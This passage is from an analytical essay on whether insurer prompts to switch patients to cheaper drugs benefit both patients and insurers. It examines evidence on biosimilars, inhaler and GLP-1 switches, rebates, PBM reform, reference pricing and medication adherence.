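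One limit is that Herndon and his co-authors work at the FDA, which had approved these products, though they pooled controlled comparisons. A bigger limit is that the trials typically did not measure how well the drug worked after the switch. *Impact of switching between reference biologics and biosimilars* partly addresses this, covering 17 trials and 6,562 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Its pooled results show little or no loss of benefit, with low to moderate certainty. The certainty about serious adverse events was very low because there were few of them.

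In ordinary practice, some patients who switch to a copy stop taking it. *What role for real-world evidence in market access of biosimilars?* summarises a review of 140 studies outside trials, which found that switching had no effect on benefit or safety. The review attributed the higher rate of stopping in some studies to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. *Drug safety and immunogenicity of tumour necrosis factor inhibitors* reports that 16% of 802 Danish patients who moved to a copy of infliximab stopped within a year, 37 of them because of reactions such as rashes and fever. Some would have stopped the original drug in that time too, but an insurer should still count everyone who stopped, because patients don't benefit from an equivalent drug they no longer take.

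Repeated switching is harder to judge. An insurer that always wanted the lowest price might move a patient from one biosimilar to the next every year or two. *Switching Among Biosimilars* covers 19 studies of such moves and reports no significant concerns, but eight of the studies had no comparison group, and only one compared patients who switched with people who had stayed on the same biosimilar.

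### A different inhaler for 260,000 veterans

The largest test of switching patients to another drug in the same class comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. In July 2021, after competitive bidding on price, it replaced Symbicort with Wixela as its preferred inhaler for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Both combine a steroid with a long-acting drug that opens the airways, but Symbicort is a spray and Wixela is a powder that the patient has to breathe in hard. Industry-funded trials had found the two drug combinations about equally effective.

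Rabin, Seelye and colleagues (2025), in *Budesonide-Formoterol Metered-Dose Inhaler vs Fluticasone-Salmeterol Dry-Powder Inhaler*, expected to confirm this. They compared each of 260,268 patients before and after the change. Patients collected 10% fewer reliever inhalers while on Wixela. But among patients who were ever hospitalized, the rate of hospital stays was 8% higher on Wixela, and among those ever hospitalized for pneumonia, the rate of pneumonia stays was 24% higher.

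The team then matched 167,331 patients who had switched with 91,226 who had stayed on other inhalers. Within 180 days, 16.14% of the switched patients had been hospitalized, against 15.64% of the others, and 1.15% had been hospitalized with pneumonia, against 1.03%. The death rate was the same in both groups. The differences are small, and the pandemic may have distorted them by changing when people sought care, but two different methods gave results in the same direction.

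Half a percentage point means about one more patient in hospital for every 200 who switch. If we assume a stay costs $15,000, the extra care costs about $75 per switched patient over the six months. A new inhaler that saved less than $12 a month would then lose the insurer money. Rabin and colleagues could not work out how much the Veterans Health Administration had actually saved.

They suspect several causes. Other studies link fluticasone, the steroid in Wixela, to more pneumonia, and older patients with weak lungs may not inhale the powder forcefully enough. Many patients also had to learn a new device while clinics were disrupted. According to *Implementation of a Metered-Dose Inhaler to Dry-Powder Inhaler National Formulary Transition*, 14.2% of the switched patients later moved to another combination inhaler. Rabin and colleagues contrast their result with a large British study in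 which patients who switched inhalers did not need more care. Most patients in that study kept the same drug, and three-quarters kept the same type of device.

There is even less controlled evidence on switching stable patients to a drug from another class, and each pair of drugs needs its own evidence. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis From Health Insurance-Requested Non-medical Switching* describes a patient who developed a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood after an insurer asked for a change of drug. A single case like this shows what can happen, but not how often.

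### A patient on a drug with a narrow safe range

A few drugs need care even when the substitute is a generic, because the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. Levothyroxine, which replaces a missing thyroid hormone, is the most common example. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test for thyrotropin, a hormone that rises when the patient gets too little of the drug and falls when the patient gets too much.

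Patients new to levothyroxine can start on a generic. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine*, adults with mild thyroid problems who consistently used one or the other reached normal thyrotropin levels at similar rates. Switching products is less predictable. According to the review *Hypothyroidism*, when the Dutch brand Thyrax ran short and patients had to move to other brands at the same dose, between 24% and 63% of them had blood results indicating too high a dose. Among patients who stayed on Thyrax, about 20% had results outside the normal range. An American study by Brito and colleagues found no such shift, so the effect of switching probably depends on the two products.

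The main American societies of hormone specialists advise another blood test six weeks after any change of thyroxine product, according to *Thyroxine and treatment of hypothyroidism*. The American Thyroid Association recommends avoiding such changes, and *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* lists frail patients, children and people with thyroid cancer as special concerns.

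Suppose a stable patient takes a brand-name drug that costs $40 a month, the generic costs $10, and a visit with a blood test costs $100. These prices are invented. Switching saves $360 a year, which more than covers one test if the patient then keeps the same generic. If the pharmacy changes supplier every few months and the patient is tested each time, four tests a year would cost $400, more than the switch saves. An insurer would need to make this comparison, but a list of price differences leaves out the cost of the tests.

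Equivalence matters more for tacrolimus, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. In *A Randomized Pharmacokinetic Study of Generic Tacrolimus Versus Reference Tacrolimus* (Alloway, Sadaka and colleagues, 2012), stable kidney transplant patients took the brand-name drug and a generic for 14 days each, in random order. In the 68 patients with usable results, total exposure to the drug on the generic was 102% of that on the brand, with a confidence interval of 97% to 108%. One of the researchers worked for Novartis, whose Sandoz division made the generic. *Bioequivalence between innovator and generic tacrolimus* (Alloway, Vinks and colleagues, 2017), a later crossover trial in liver and kidney transplant patients, also found the products equivalent.

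Some patients may not match the averages found in adults. *Case report* describes a child who, after a stem cell transplant, could not reach an effective dose once a generic had replaced the brand. But Ball (2017), in *Bioequivalence of twice-daily oral tacrolimus in transplant recipients*, points out that many transplant patients pay for these drugs themselves and that high costs contribute to missed doses, so refusing every switch would also carry a risk. The sensible course is to allow the switch, with the transplant team supervising it and measuring the drug in the blood afterwards.

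### Wegovy in place of Zepbound

On 1 July 2025 CVS Caremark, one of the three largest PBMs, removed the weight-loss drug Zepbound from its most widely used drug lists and made Wegovy the preferred choice. Reuters reported that the company had negotiated a better price with Wegovy's maker, Novo Nordisk. Wegovy contains semaglutide, which imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, while Zepbound contains tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second hormone.

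Tirzepatide and semaglutide are not equivalent on average. In *Tirzepatide as Compared with Semaglutide for the Treatment of Obesity*, Aronne, Horn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults with obesity but without diabetes to the highest dose they could tolerate of one drug or the other. After 72 weeks, the 751 participants had lost 20.2% of their weight on tirzepatide and 13.7% on semaglutide, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025). For someone who weighs 110 kilograms, the difference is about 7 kilograms. NEJM Clinician noted that tirzepatide's maker, Eli Lilly, ran the trial and that participants knew which drug they were taking. That is unlikely to explain so large a gap. *Comparative effectiveness of tirzepatide and semaglutide for obesity management* found a smaller gap in records from ordinary practice, with weight loss of 11.15% on tirzepatide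 and 8.83% on semaglutide after six months.

CVS Health's *Improving access and affordability to high-cost weight management drugs* (2025) compares the drugs using figures from another study, in which people lost 13.2 to 22 pounds on semaglutide and 15.4 to 28.6 on tirzepatide. It concludes that both work and that the health benefit does not depend on losing the most weight possible. That is reasonable for patients who would reach a healthy weight on either drug, but not for those who need the stronger effect. It also does not cover sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. Bloomberg Government's *CVS Caremark's Boosting of Wegovy Over Zepbound Fuels Lawsuits* (2025) reports that patients who sued over the decision relied on the fact that Zepbound (tirzepatide) was the only drug the FDA had approved for this condition.

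The better defence of the decision is that a lower price lets employers cover more people. Judging roughly from the trial, Wegovy would have to cost about a third less than Zepbound for a fixed budget to produce the same total weight loss, because patients lost about two-thirds as much weight on it (13.7% against 20.2%). The prices CVS negotiated are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Wegovy was cheap enough. Even if it was, the benefit would go to people who could not otherwise get a drug, while patients already doing well on Zepbound would be worse off.

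CVS allowed exceptions for people whose doctors supplied evidence that they had tried Wegovy and had lost too little weight or had intolerable side effects. Patients who had started on Zepbound and were doing well did not qualify, because they had never failed on Wegovy.

Farrar, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AMCP 2026*, measured switching in the records of 854,054 patients on this group of drugs. Before the announcement, 0.6% of Zepbound users switched to a different drug each month. Between June and July 2025, 9.7% did, and about eight in ten of them went to Wegovy. The rate was 0.6% again from October. The study did not separate CVS Caremark's members from other patients, so the share who switched was probably much higher among people who had lost coverage. It also did not count patients who stopped treatment altogether.

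No published study appears to have followed the weight of patients who made this change. *Beyond efficacy* describes an earlier trial that gives an idea of the risk for those who stopped. Its 670 participants had lost an average of 20.9% of their weight on tirzepatide. Those who then switched to a placebo regained 14% over the next year, while those who continued lost another 5.5%.

In May 2026, CVS Health announced in *CVS Caremark delivers affordability and access to GLP-1 weight management medications* (2026) that Zepbound would return to its lists of covered drugs on 1 October as an additional preferred option. *CVS Caremark to put Zepbound back on formulary and add Foundayo* (Myshko, 2026) reports that people taking semaglutide would be able to continue. A patient could thus have lost coverage for a drug that was working, changed to a weaker one, and regained coverage for the original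 after 15 months, although neither drug had changed. Such reversals are common in this market. GoodRx research reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) found that 12 million people lost coverage for Zepbound and 12 million for Wegovy between 2025 and 2026.

### Who draws up the list of alternatives

Lumiata's model does not include a list of which drugs can replace which, so an insurer would have to get one elsewhere, usually from its PBM. CVS Health says that an independent expert committee evaluates which treatments are clinically appropriate, and that employers and insurers may then adopt or adapt the list. The PBM's negotiations with drug makers influence which of the acceptable drugs it prefers.

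A trial at NYU Langone, a large health system in New York, shows how much depends on which options are listed as equivalent. Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, studied software that suggested up to three cheaper options while a doctor was prescribing. Each patient's pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) decided what counted as clinically equivalent. An option could be a different drug, a longer supply of the same drug, or delivery by post. The medical record system already chose generics by default, so the software rarely had to suggest one.

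Of almost 1.4 million prescriptions in 2021, about 60,000, or 4%, qualified for a suggestion. For two-thirds of prescriptions, the software found no cheaper alternative that met its rules. Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) varied substantially in whether they offered an alternative for a given drug, so two patients with the same prescription could get different advice because their employers had hired different PBMs. Some of this variation comes from prices rather than medical judgement, since an equivalent drug that costs the patient more would not appear. A doctor who sees only the suggestions cannot tell whether a drug was left out because of its price or for medical reasons.

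An insurer could reduce this problem by publishing its list with the evidence for each pair of drugs and stating whether that evidence covers new or stable patients. SURMOUNT-5, for instance, compared people starting treatment, so even if it had found the drugs equally effective, that would not have justified switching patients who were already doing well.

### What claims data leave out

Insurance claims show which drug a patient collected, when, and what it cost, but not why the doctor chose it. A doctor may prescribe a more expensive inhaler because the patient cannot breathe in hard enough to use a cheaper powder inhaler, or avoid a cheaper tablet because of a kidney test result or an allergy to one of its dyes. These facts are in the medical record or the doctor's memory.

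The most important gap in claims data is earlier failure on the cheaper drug. Claims show this only if the patient tried the drug while the same insurer was paying and within the period the data cover. Lumiata had claims from 2015 to 2017, so a member who stopped taking a cheaper drug in 2013 because of side effects would have looked like someone who had never tried it. Free samples and prescriptions that patients pay for in cash leave no claim.

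Insurers can still use claims to avoid some bad suggestions. If a patient filled prescriptions for the cheaper drug two or three times and then switched to the more expensive one, the insurer should assume the doctor had a reason. It could also exclude drugs with a narrow safe dose range unless the prompt includes a follow-up test, and suggest a different active ingredient only for new prescriptions. For everyone else, the insurer has to ask the doctor why the patient takes the more expensive drug before proposing a replacement.

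## Who keeps the saving

A cheaper drug that works equally well saves the patient money only if they pay less for it at the pharmacy. The third premise of the win-win argument is that a worthwhile part of the saving reaches the patient. Testing this premise requires distinguishing five amounts, because a month's supply of a drug can have several prices at once.

The patient and the insurer share the allowed amount for a drug. The drug also has a list price, which the manufacturer sets, and a net price, which is the list price minus any rebate. For a brand-name drug, the allowed amount is usually close to the list price, and the two are equal in the invented examples that follow.

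### One swap under four benefit designs

Suppose a doctor replaces a drug that costs $300 a month with an equivalent that costs $30, and neither carries a rebate. The total cost falls by $270 a month under any plan, but who keeps that saving depends on the plan's terms.

| Benefit design | Patient pays | Insurer pays | Patient saves | Insurer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% coinsurance | $75, then $7.50 | $225, then $22.50 | $67.50 | $202.50 |
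| Flat $20 copayment | $20, then $20 | $280, then $10 | $0 | $270 |
| Deductible not yet met | $300, then $30 | $0, then $0 | $270 | $0 |
| Past the yearly spending cap | $0, then $0 | $300, then $30 | $0 | $270 |

The patient and the insurer both save immediately only under the coinsurance plan. With the flat copayment or past the cap, the patient switches drugs but pays the same as before. Before the deductible is met, the patient keeps the whole saving, so the insurer has no immediate reason to prompt the doctor. An insurer that sent prompts only when its own payment would fall that month would skip the patients who could save the most.

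Many plans have several copayments instead of one. Robinson, Whaley and colleagues (2020), in *Physician and Patient Adjustment to Reference Pricing for Drugs*, describe a common pattern of about $10 for generics, $30 for brands with large rebates and $75 for other brands. There, a switch from the highest copayment to the lowest would save the patient $65 and the insurer $205. An insurer with a flat $20 copayment could also save the patient money by waiving it on the cheaper drug, and would still save $250 a month itself.

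The saving is split differently over a full year, because most patients pass through more than one row of the table. Jane's plan has a $1,500 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $5,000 limit, and this example assumes that drugs count toward the same deductible and limit as other care. If Jane needs only the $300 drug, she pays the full price for five months and $60 a month for the other seven, a total of $1,920. The insurer pays $1,680. On the $30 drug, she pays $360 and the insurer pays nothing. Switching therefore saves Jane $1,560 and the insurer $1,680, an almost even split.

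Suppose that Jane also has a $40,000 operation that year. She reaches the $5,000 limit on either drug, so the swap saves her nothing and the insurer keeps all $3,240. She may spend less on drugs in the months before the operation, but she then owes more of the hospital bill. Cost-prediction models are designed to find people who will have large bills, and these people are the most likely to reach their limit. A programme that started with the members ranked highest by the model would tend to pick patients who would save little.

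Real payments vary as much as the invented ones. Trish, Van Nuys and colleagues (2024), in *The Inflation Reduction Act and Patient Costs for Drugs*, examined all 2021 Medicare prescription claims for three heart failure drugs, except those of people with low-income subsidies or in some types of plan. For a 30-day supply of one of the drugs, sacubitril/valsartan, the median patient paid $563 in the deductible phase, $47 in the next phase, $153 in the "coverage gap", and $31 once spending was very high. Few claims fell in the deductible phase, but from May onward more than a third fell in the gap each month. A doctor therefore had to know how much a patient had already spent that year to work out what a switch would save them.

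### Medicare's yearly cap

Congress has since removed the coverage gap, and Medicare's yearly cap on what patients pay for drugs rose from $2,000 in 2025 to $2,100 in 2026. Trish and colleagues expected the change to lower patients' costs and spread them more evenly, but left open how it would affect adherence.

For patients with high drug bills, the cap weakens the third premise. Suppose a patient's share of several drugs comes to $700 a month in 2026, so the patient reaches the cap in March. If the doctor replaces a $300 drug on 25% coinsurance with the $30 drug at the start of the year, the monthly share drops to $632.50 and the patient reaches the cap in April. The patient pays $2,100 for the year either way. The plan keeps nearly all the saving, although in Medicare the government and the drug maker share in it because they also pay part of the cost beyond the cap.

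Many of the members that Prime Therapeutics' Medicare model flags will hit the cap whichever drug they take, so a lower price is a poor reason to ask them to switch. Patients who would stay below the cap, or who would drop below it with one switch, are better candidates.

### When a rebate reverses the ranking

Rebates cause a more serious problem, because the drug that is cheaper for the insurer can be more expensive for the patient. For example, Drug X has a list price of $300 and its maker pays a $200 rebate, while Drug Y has a list price of $150 and no rebate. The patient pays 25% coinsurance on the list price, and the insurer receives the whole rebate.

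| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | $150 |
| Rebate | $200 | $0 |
| Net price | $100 | $150 |
| Patient pays | $75 | $37.50 |
| Insurer pays after the rebate | $25 | $112.50 |

Prompting doctors to switch patients from Y to X would save the insurer $87.50 a month per patient, but each patient would pay $37.50 more. Under a plan that advertises 25% coinsurance, a patient on X pays 75% of the drug's net price. The conflict is worse before the patient meets the deductible, when the patient pays $300 for X instead of $150 for Y. The insurer pays nothing for either drug during that time but still collects the $200 rebate on X.

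A model trained on allowed amounts would predict a cost of $300 for X and $150 for Y, because claims leave out rebates. If the insurer used those predictions to ask doctors to switch patients from X to Y, each switch would save the patient $37.50 a month and cost the insurer $87.50. An insurer that checked the suggestion against its rebates would drop it, even though the patient would have gained.

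Training the model on net prices would not solve this, because X would then look cheaper and the prompts would raise patients' costs. An insurer that wants to help both sides needs two calculations for each swap, one of its own payment after rebates and one of the patient's payment. The difficulty is the missing rebate figure rather than prediction, since the insurer already has the patient's benefit terms and spending to date.

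Some insurers and employers may not know that figure. According to KFF, contracts between PBMs and drug makers are generally secret, and health plans often cannot tell what their PBM pays for drugs. The PBM may also keep part of the rebate. If it kept $100 of the $200, the insurer would pay $125 for X and $112.50 for Y. The patient and the insurer would both be better off with Y, but the PBM would earn more from X.

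In this example, the plan could remove the conflict between patient and insurer by subtracting the rebate before calculating the coinsurance. The patient would then pay 25% of $100, or $25, for X, and the insurer would pay $75. Both would pay less for X than for Y, so a prompt in favour of X would benefit both. However, the insurer would lose $50 a month on every patient who already takes X.

### The 2026 law and the insulin case

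Congress has dealt with part of this problem in a law enacted on 3 February 2026, summarized by the law firm Mintz in *Congress Passes Landmark PBM Reform in 2026 Spending Bill* (2026). PBMs that serve private employers' health plans must hand over all rebates to the plan every quarter and let the plan audit the contracts. At least twice a year, they must also report gross and net drug spending and members' out-of-pocket spending. For calendar-year plans, the employer rules start on 1 January 2029, according to Foley & Lardner's *PBM Reform Cheat Sheet*. In Medicare, from 2028, PBMs may earn only flat fees that do not vary with a drug's price or rebate.

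These rules send the rebate to the plan, which has no duty to pass it on to the patient who bought the drug. In the example, the PBM could no longer keep $100 of the rebate on drug X, so the insurer's cost would fall from $125 to $25, but the patient would still pay $75. The law removes the PBM's reason to prefer X but gives the insurer a stronger one. It may still make honest prompts easier, because plans will have the net prices they need to check each swap.

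In *Federal PBM Compensation Shifts* (2026), a commentary in a managed care journal, Kayla Holland expects PBMs to compete more on measurable net savings. They may also replace lost rebate income with narrower drug lists and stricter approval rules. If so, doctors could receive more requests to switch patients to other drugs, whether or not the patients pay less.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has gone further toward lowering what patients pay. It sued the three largest PBMs over insulin, alleging that they made manufacturers compete on the size of the rebate instead of the net price. According to the complaint, manufacturers raised list prices to offer larger rebates, and patients whose payments were based on the list price paid more. The alleged pattern is the same as in the X and Y example, but on a national scale. There was no final ruling on the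 allegations against the companies that settled.

Express Scripts settled with the FTC in February 2026. Its proposed order requires a standard contract that bases members' payments on a drug's net cost, and the FTC expects the order to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years. CVS Caremark agreed to similar terms in July. Its standard contract must pass rebates to members at the pharmacy counter, which the FTC estimates will be worth up to $4.5 billion over ten years, on top of up to $8.5 billion in other savings. The FTC made these estimates before the terms had any effect.

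The third company, OptumRx, had no announced settlement by late October. In June the FTC paused its case against Optum to consider a proposed agreement, and the agency's case page, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the whole matter as pending. A court has dismissed the PBMs' lawsuit against the agency, as Parduhn (2026) reported in *Court dismisses PBMs' lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements*.

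Critics doubt that the settlements will help many patients. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours strict competition enforcement, points out that the main terms apply only to the "Standard Offering". An employer may negotiate a different contract and share the gains with the PBM. It might want to do so because, in the drug X example, calculating coinsurance on the net price costs the plan $50 a month for each patient. Some employers would accept that cost for the sake of their staff, but the orders leave the choice to them. Six Democratic members of Congress also objected that the two settlements imposed no fines and gave patients no refunds, according to *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026), a notice from NCPA, a trade group for independent pharmacists.

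### Reference pricing

A plan can also give the patient the entire saving from each switch. Under reference pricing, the plan pays only up to the price of the cheapest drug in a class, and a patient who takes another drug pays the difference. With a $10 copayment, the patient in the first example would pay $10 for the $30 drug and $280 for the $300 drug, and the plan would pay $20 either way. Switching saves the patient $270, but only because the plan no longer covers the difference in price. The doctor can request an exemption on clinical grounds.

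Robinson and colleagues studied what happened when the Reta Trust, which buys health insurance for Catholic organisations, introduced this scheme in July 2013. It covered 70 classes of mostly oral drugs and left out expensive specialty drugs. The researchers compared the trust with a sample of public employees in California whose plan, CalPERS, did not change its rules. They used 1.2 million claims from the trust and 2.1 million from CalPERS, from July 2010 to December 2017, and measured how much more the trust's figures changed after the scheme began than those of CalPERS did.

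| Change at the trust compared with CalPERS | First 30 months | Months 31 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prescriptions for the low-priced drug | up 5.1 percentage points | up 6.2 percentage points |
| What the patient paid per prescription | up 10.3% (not statistically significant) | down 21.3% |
| Price paid per prescription | down 19.1% | up 7.2% (not statistically significant) |

Doctors moved patients to cheaper drugs, a change pharmacists could not make on their own. But some patients stayed on expensive drugs and began to pay the difference, which probably explains the early rise in what patients paid. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.6% to a rise of 23.6%, so the rise could be due to chance. By the last two years, patients were paying clearly less than before.

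The researchers conclude that both employers and patients gained in the end. Their table only partly supports this, because no single period shows a statistically clear gain for both. In the first period, the price fell but patients' payments did not. In the second, patients' payments fell, but the price estimate was too imprecise to rule out anything from a 12.6% drop to a 31.4% rise.

The later result is harder to interpret because the trust changed its PBM in January 2016, the first month of the second period. The new company had different contracts, so a drug that had been the cheapest in its class might no longer be. Patients who had already switched once could face a higher payment unless they switched again. The later figures therefore reflect both doctors' growing familiarity with the scheme and the effects of new prices.

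The estimate for patients also depends on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average payment per prescription fell from $17.60 to $13.40 (24%) at the trust and from $12.20 to $9.80 (20%) at CalPERS, which had no reference pricing. The adjusted analysis is probably the better guide because the two groups differed, but the small unadjusted gap warrants some caution.

A cost prompt without reference pricing would avoid the early harm, since patients whose doctors ignored it would pay the same as before. But patients would not have the strong financial reason to switch that the trust's patients had. The study is therefore better evidence that patients can share in a saving when the benefit is designed that way than that a letter to the doctor will produce a saving.

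### Whether savings lower premiums

An insurer could reply that the patient's pharmacy bill is the wrong place to look for the saving, because spending less on drugs lets it lower premiums for everyone in the plan. Lumiata's pricing work suggests how this might happen, since an insurer that expects lower costs can quote an employer less at renewal. When the employer pays the claims itself, it keeps the saving and could spend it on wages or better benefits.

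The reply has merit, but the patient who switches drugs gains very little. Suppose one patient in an employer group of 540 has a flat copayment and makes the $270 switch. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, premiums fall by 50 cents per member per month. The patient who took the risk gets the same 50 cents as everyone else, and less if the employer pays most of the premium. A lower premium also does not reduce what the patient pays at the pharmacy, so it cannot improve adherence in the way the win-win argument requires.

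Rebates involve the same trade in reverse. KFF explains that passing rebates to patients at the pharmacy would help people who take drugs with large rebates, but could raise premiums for all members. If 20 people in the group of 540 took drug X, calculating their coinsurance on the net price would save each of them $50 a month. The insurer would need about $1.85 more per member per month to cover it. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on what insurance is for. Currently, the higher coinsurance for people who need drug X slightly lowers premiums for members who need no drugs.

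There is little evidence on how much of a saving reaches premiums. PCMA's *Inside PBM Reform*, a page from the PBMs' trade association, cites a survey in which more than 80% of employers said they used rebates to lower premiums, and nearly 90% said they used them to lower patients' out-of-pocket costs. These figures don't show how much of the rebates employers passed on, so an employer that passed on only a tenth could be included. In another article, PCMA says that employers already receive nearly all the rebates. If that is right, the new law will give them little extra money to cut premiums.

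The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, has a more neutral view. KFF reports that the CBO earlier assumed that better information about PBMs would help insurers reduce drug costs, and that premiums for employer plans would then fall modestly. The CBO expected the savings to shrink over time, and it published no estimate for the rule that gives plans all the rebates. Holland adds that plans will have to pay for the extra audits and reports, which may push premiums or patients' payments up again.

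These forecasts concern the supervision of PBMs, and there appears to be no published study of how much an insurer's savings from steering doctors reduce its premiums. An insurer that relies on this defence could supply the evidence by publishing, for each programme of prompts, how much the programme saved in total, how much of that went to the patients who switched, and how much the insurer took off the next year's premiums.

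## Out-of-pocket cost and adherence

The fourth premise of the win-win argument is that patients who pay less take more of their medicine, and that taking more makes them healthier. Lumiata's team stated the first part and only implied the second. There is good evidence that lower prices increase adherence, but usually by only a few percentage points. The evidence on health is mixed, and the most striking result comes from people whose drugs suddenly became much more expensive.

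### How researchers measure adherence

Most studies use pharmacy records to calculate the share of days on which a patient had a supply of the drug. Someone who collects nine 30-day supplies over 360 days has enough for 270 days, or 75%. Researchers often call a patient fully adherent at 80% or more. The records show what patients collected, which may be more than they took.

The result also depends on how researchers treat people who never fill a prescription. *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction* (Choudhry, Avorn and colleagues, 2011) counted them as taking nothing. It studied patients who had recently had a heart attack, and those with ordinary insurance had a supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, on 49% of days. Among patients who had filled at least one statin prescription, the figure was 65%. About a quarter had filled none, including some who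 had lost their insurance. A prescription that nobody collects leaves no claim, so a model like Lumiata's cannot detect patients who abandon their prescriptions at the pharmacy.

Cost-related nonadherence means skipping doses, taking smaller ones, or delaying or not filling a prescription to save money. Only surveys directly identify cost as the reason, because they can ask people why they miss doses, but the answers depend on memory and honesty.

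Estimates of how many people skip medicine because of cost vary with the question asked. More than one in four American adults report difficulty affording their medicines, according to AJMC's *IRA Drug Provisions Linked to Significant Drop in Medicare Medication Nonadherence* (2026), but that includes people who still take every dose. Choudhry and colleagues cite a 2004 figure of one in three people who had left a prescription unfilled or reduced a dose within a year because of cost. Kshirsagar and colleagues say that more than half of people with employer insurance skip or postpone care and prescriptions because of cost, a figure that combines missed drugs with missed appointments. None of these is a current national rate of skipped doses, which is probably below one in four because many people who find their drugs hard to afford buy them anyway.

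### Why comparing patients misleads

Comparing people who take their medicines with people who don't does not reliably show whether adherence improves health, because the two groups differ in other ways. In drug trials that track every dose, patients who miss more doses often do worse even when the pills are placebos, as Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021) point out in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*. Missing a placebo cannot make anyone ill, but people who are frail, depressed or living alone may miss more pills and also have more heart attacks.

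Comparing people who pay different prices can be just as misleading. *Association between out-of-pocket costs and treatment patterns in psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis* covers 19,284 patients. Those who paid $250 to $499 a month were 77% more likely to adhere to treatment than those who paid less than $15, but this does not show that higher prices improve adherence. The researchers suggest that many patients with very small payments relied on short-term assistance that could run out, while patients with larger payments were taking drugs that their PBMs favoured. Patients who paid $1,000 or more were 20% less likely to adhere than those who paid the least.

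Baker-Goering, Roy and Howard (2019), in *Relationship Between Adherence to Antihypertensive Medication Regimen and Out-of-Pocket Costs*, studied people aged 35 to 64 with employer insurance who took blood pressure drugs. As expected, the odds of nonadherence rose with cost, by up to 78%. However, the study's design cannot show whether price or some other difference between the patients was responsible. Studies in which chance or a rule change set the price are more convincing.

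### Whether patients who pay less take more

The 2019 study by Callaghan and colleagues, which Lumiata's team cites on adherence, measured what patients paid. The American Academy of Neurology's *Out-of-Pocket Costs for Neurologic Medications Rise Sharply Over 12 Years* (2019) reports that the researchers examined claims from more than 912,000 people across five neurological conditions. Average payments for multiple sclerosis drugs rose from $15 a month in 2004 to $309 in 2016. That year, patients in high-deductible plans paid $661 and everyone else paid $246. The academy mentions patients taking less medicine only as a finding of earlier studies, so the citation supports Lumiata's statement that patients are paying more, but not its statement that they take less as a result.

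The same research group did study adherence a year later. Michigan Medicine's *Costs Deter Patients from Taking Prescribed Medications* describes the two studies separately, and *Lower Adherence Linked to Higher Out of Pocket Costs in Neurologic Disorders* (Hoffman, 2020) reports the later one, by Reynolds and colleagues. Reynolds and colleagues chose drugs that work about equally well but cost patients different amounts, which is very close to the situation Lumiata had in mind. They used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of price from other differences between patients.

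An extra $50 in out-of-pocket cost reduced the supply of medication that patients collected in their first six months by about 9% for those taking gabapentin or a similar drug for nerve damage, and by about 12% for those taking dementia drugs. The estimates for a second group of nerve drugs and for Parkinson's drugs were also reductions, but could be due to chance. The patients were starting treatment, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to being asked to give up a drug that already works.

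*The impact of the socioeconomic factor on Parkinson's disease medication adherence* reports that ropinirole and pramipexole cost the same from 2004 to 2007, when adherence to the two differed by about half a percentage point or less. After pramipexole became more expensive, adherence was 3 to 9 percentage points higher among patients on ropinirole.

Randomised trials have tested the effect of making drugs free. One of them, MI FREEE, by Choudhry and colleagues, enrolled 5,855 heart attack patients with an average age of 54. The insurer Aetna waived all charges for statins, beta-blockers and two related kinds of blood pressure drug for 2,845 of them. The other 3,010 kept their usual coverage. The researchers randomly assigned whole employers and other plan sponsors, so everyone in a plan had the same benefits. Before the trial, the average copayments for a month's supply were about $25 for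 a statin and $13 for each of the other types. A patient taking a statin, a beta-blocker and one of the blood pressure drugs would therefore save about $51 a month.

Patients who got the drugs free had them on more days than the other group, by 4 to 6 percentage points depending on the type of drug. They had statins on 55% of days, compared with 49% in the other group. The proportion of patients who had all three types on at least 80% of days was 12.1%, compared with 8.9%. Adherence to other medicines, such as antidepressants, was about the same in both groups. The trial did not change the price of those medicines, which suggests that price caused the difference.

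The ACCESS trial in Alberta, Canada, studied 4,761 older people with low incomes and a high risk of heart disease. Researchers waived the usual 30% copayment on 15 types of heart drug for a randomly chosen group, saving them about CA$35 a month on average. *Eliminating Medication Copayments for Low-Income Older Adults at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2023) reports that over a median of three years, 72% of that group adhered to statins, compared with 69% of the others.

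In both trials, free drugs eliminated only about a tenth of nonadherence. In MI FREEE, patients with usual coverage had no statin on 51% of days, and free drugs reduced that by 6 percentage points. In the Alberta trial, 31% of patients with the usual copayment were not adherent, and free drugs reduced that by 3 points.

Medicare made two changes in January 2024 under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law. It ended the 5% coinsurance that patients with very high drug spending still paid, which capped their yearly costs at about $3,300. It also extended full subsidies from people with incomes up to 135% of the federal poverty level to those with incomes up to 150%. A study in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) used a national survey to find out whether patients with heart disease or major risk factors then skipped fewer doses. According to the American College of Cardiology's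 *Medicare Reforms Linked to Fewer Seniors Skipping Heart Medications* (2026), the researchers made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in cost-related nonadherence |
|---|---|
| 923 people newly eligible for full subsidies, against 4,710 poorer people who already had them | 5.5 points lower |
| 25,522 Medicare members aged 65 or over, against 5,332 privately insured people aged 60 to 64 | 2.1 points lower |
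| Medicare members with incomes too high for the subsidy, against the poorest members | No significant difference |

The first result is the largest but also imprecise, with a confidence interval in AJMC from 10.9 to 0.2 points lower. For people who gained only the cap, AJMC's estimate is 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 3.9 points lower to 0.5 points higher. Only a minority of patients spend enough to reach a $3,300 cap, so a small average effect is unsurprising.

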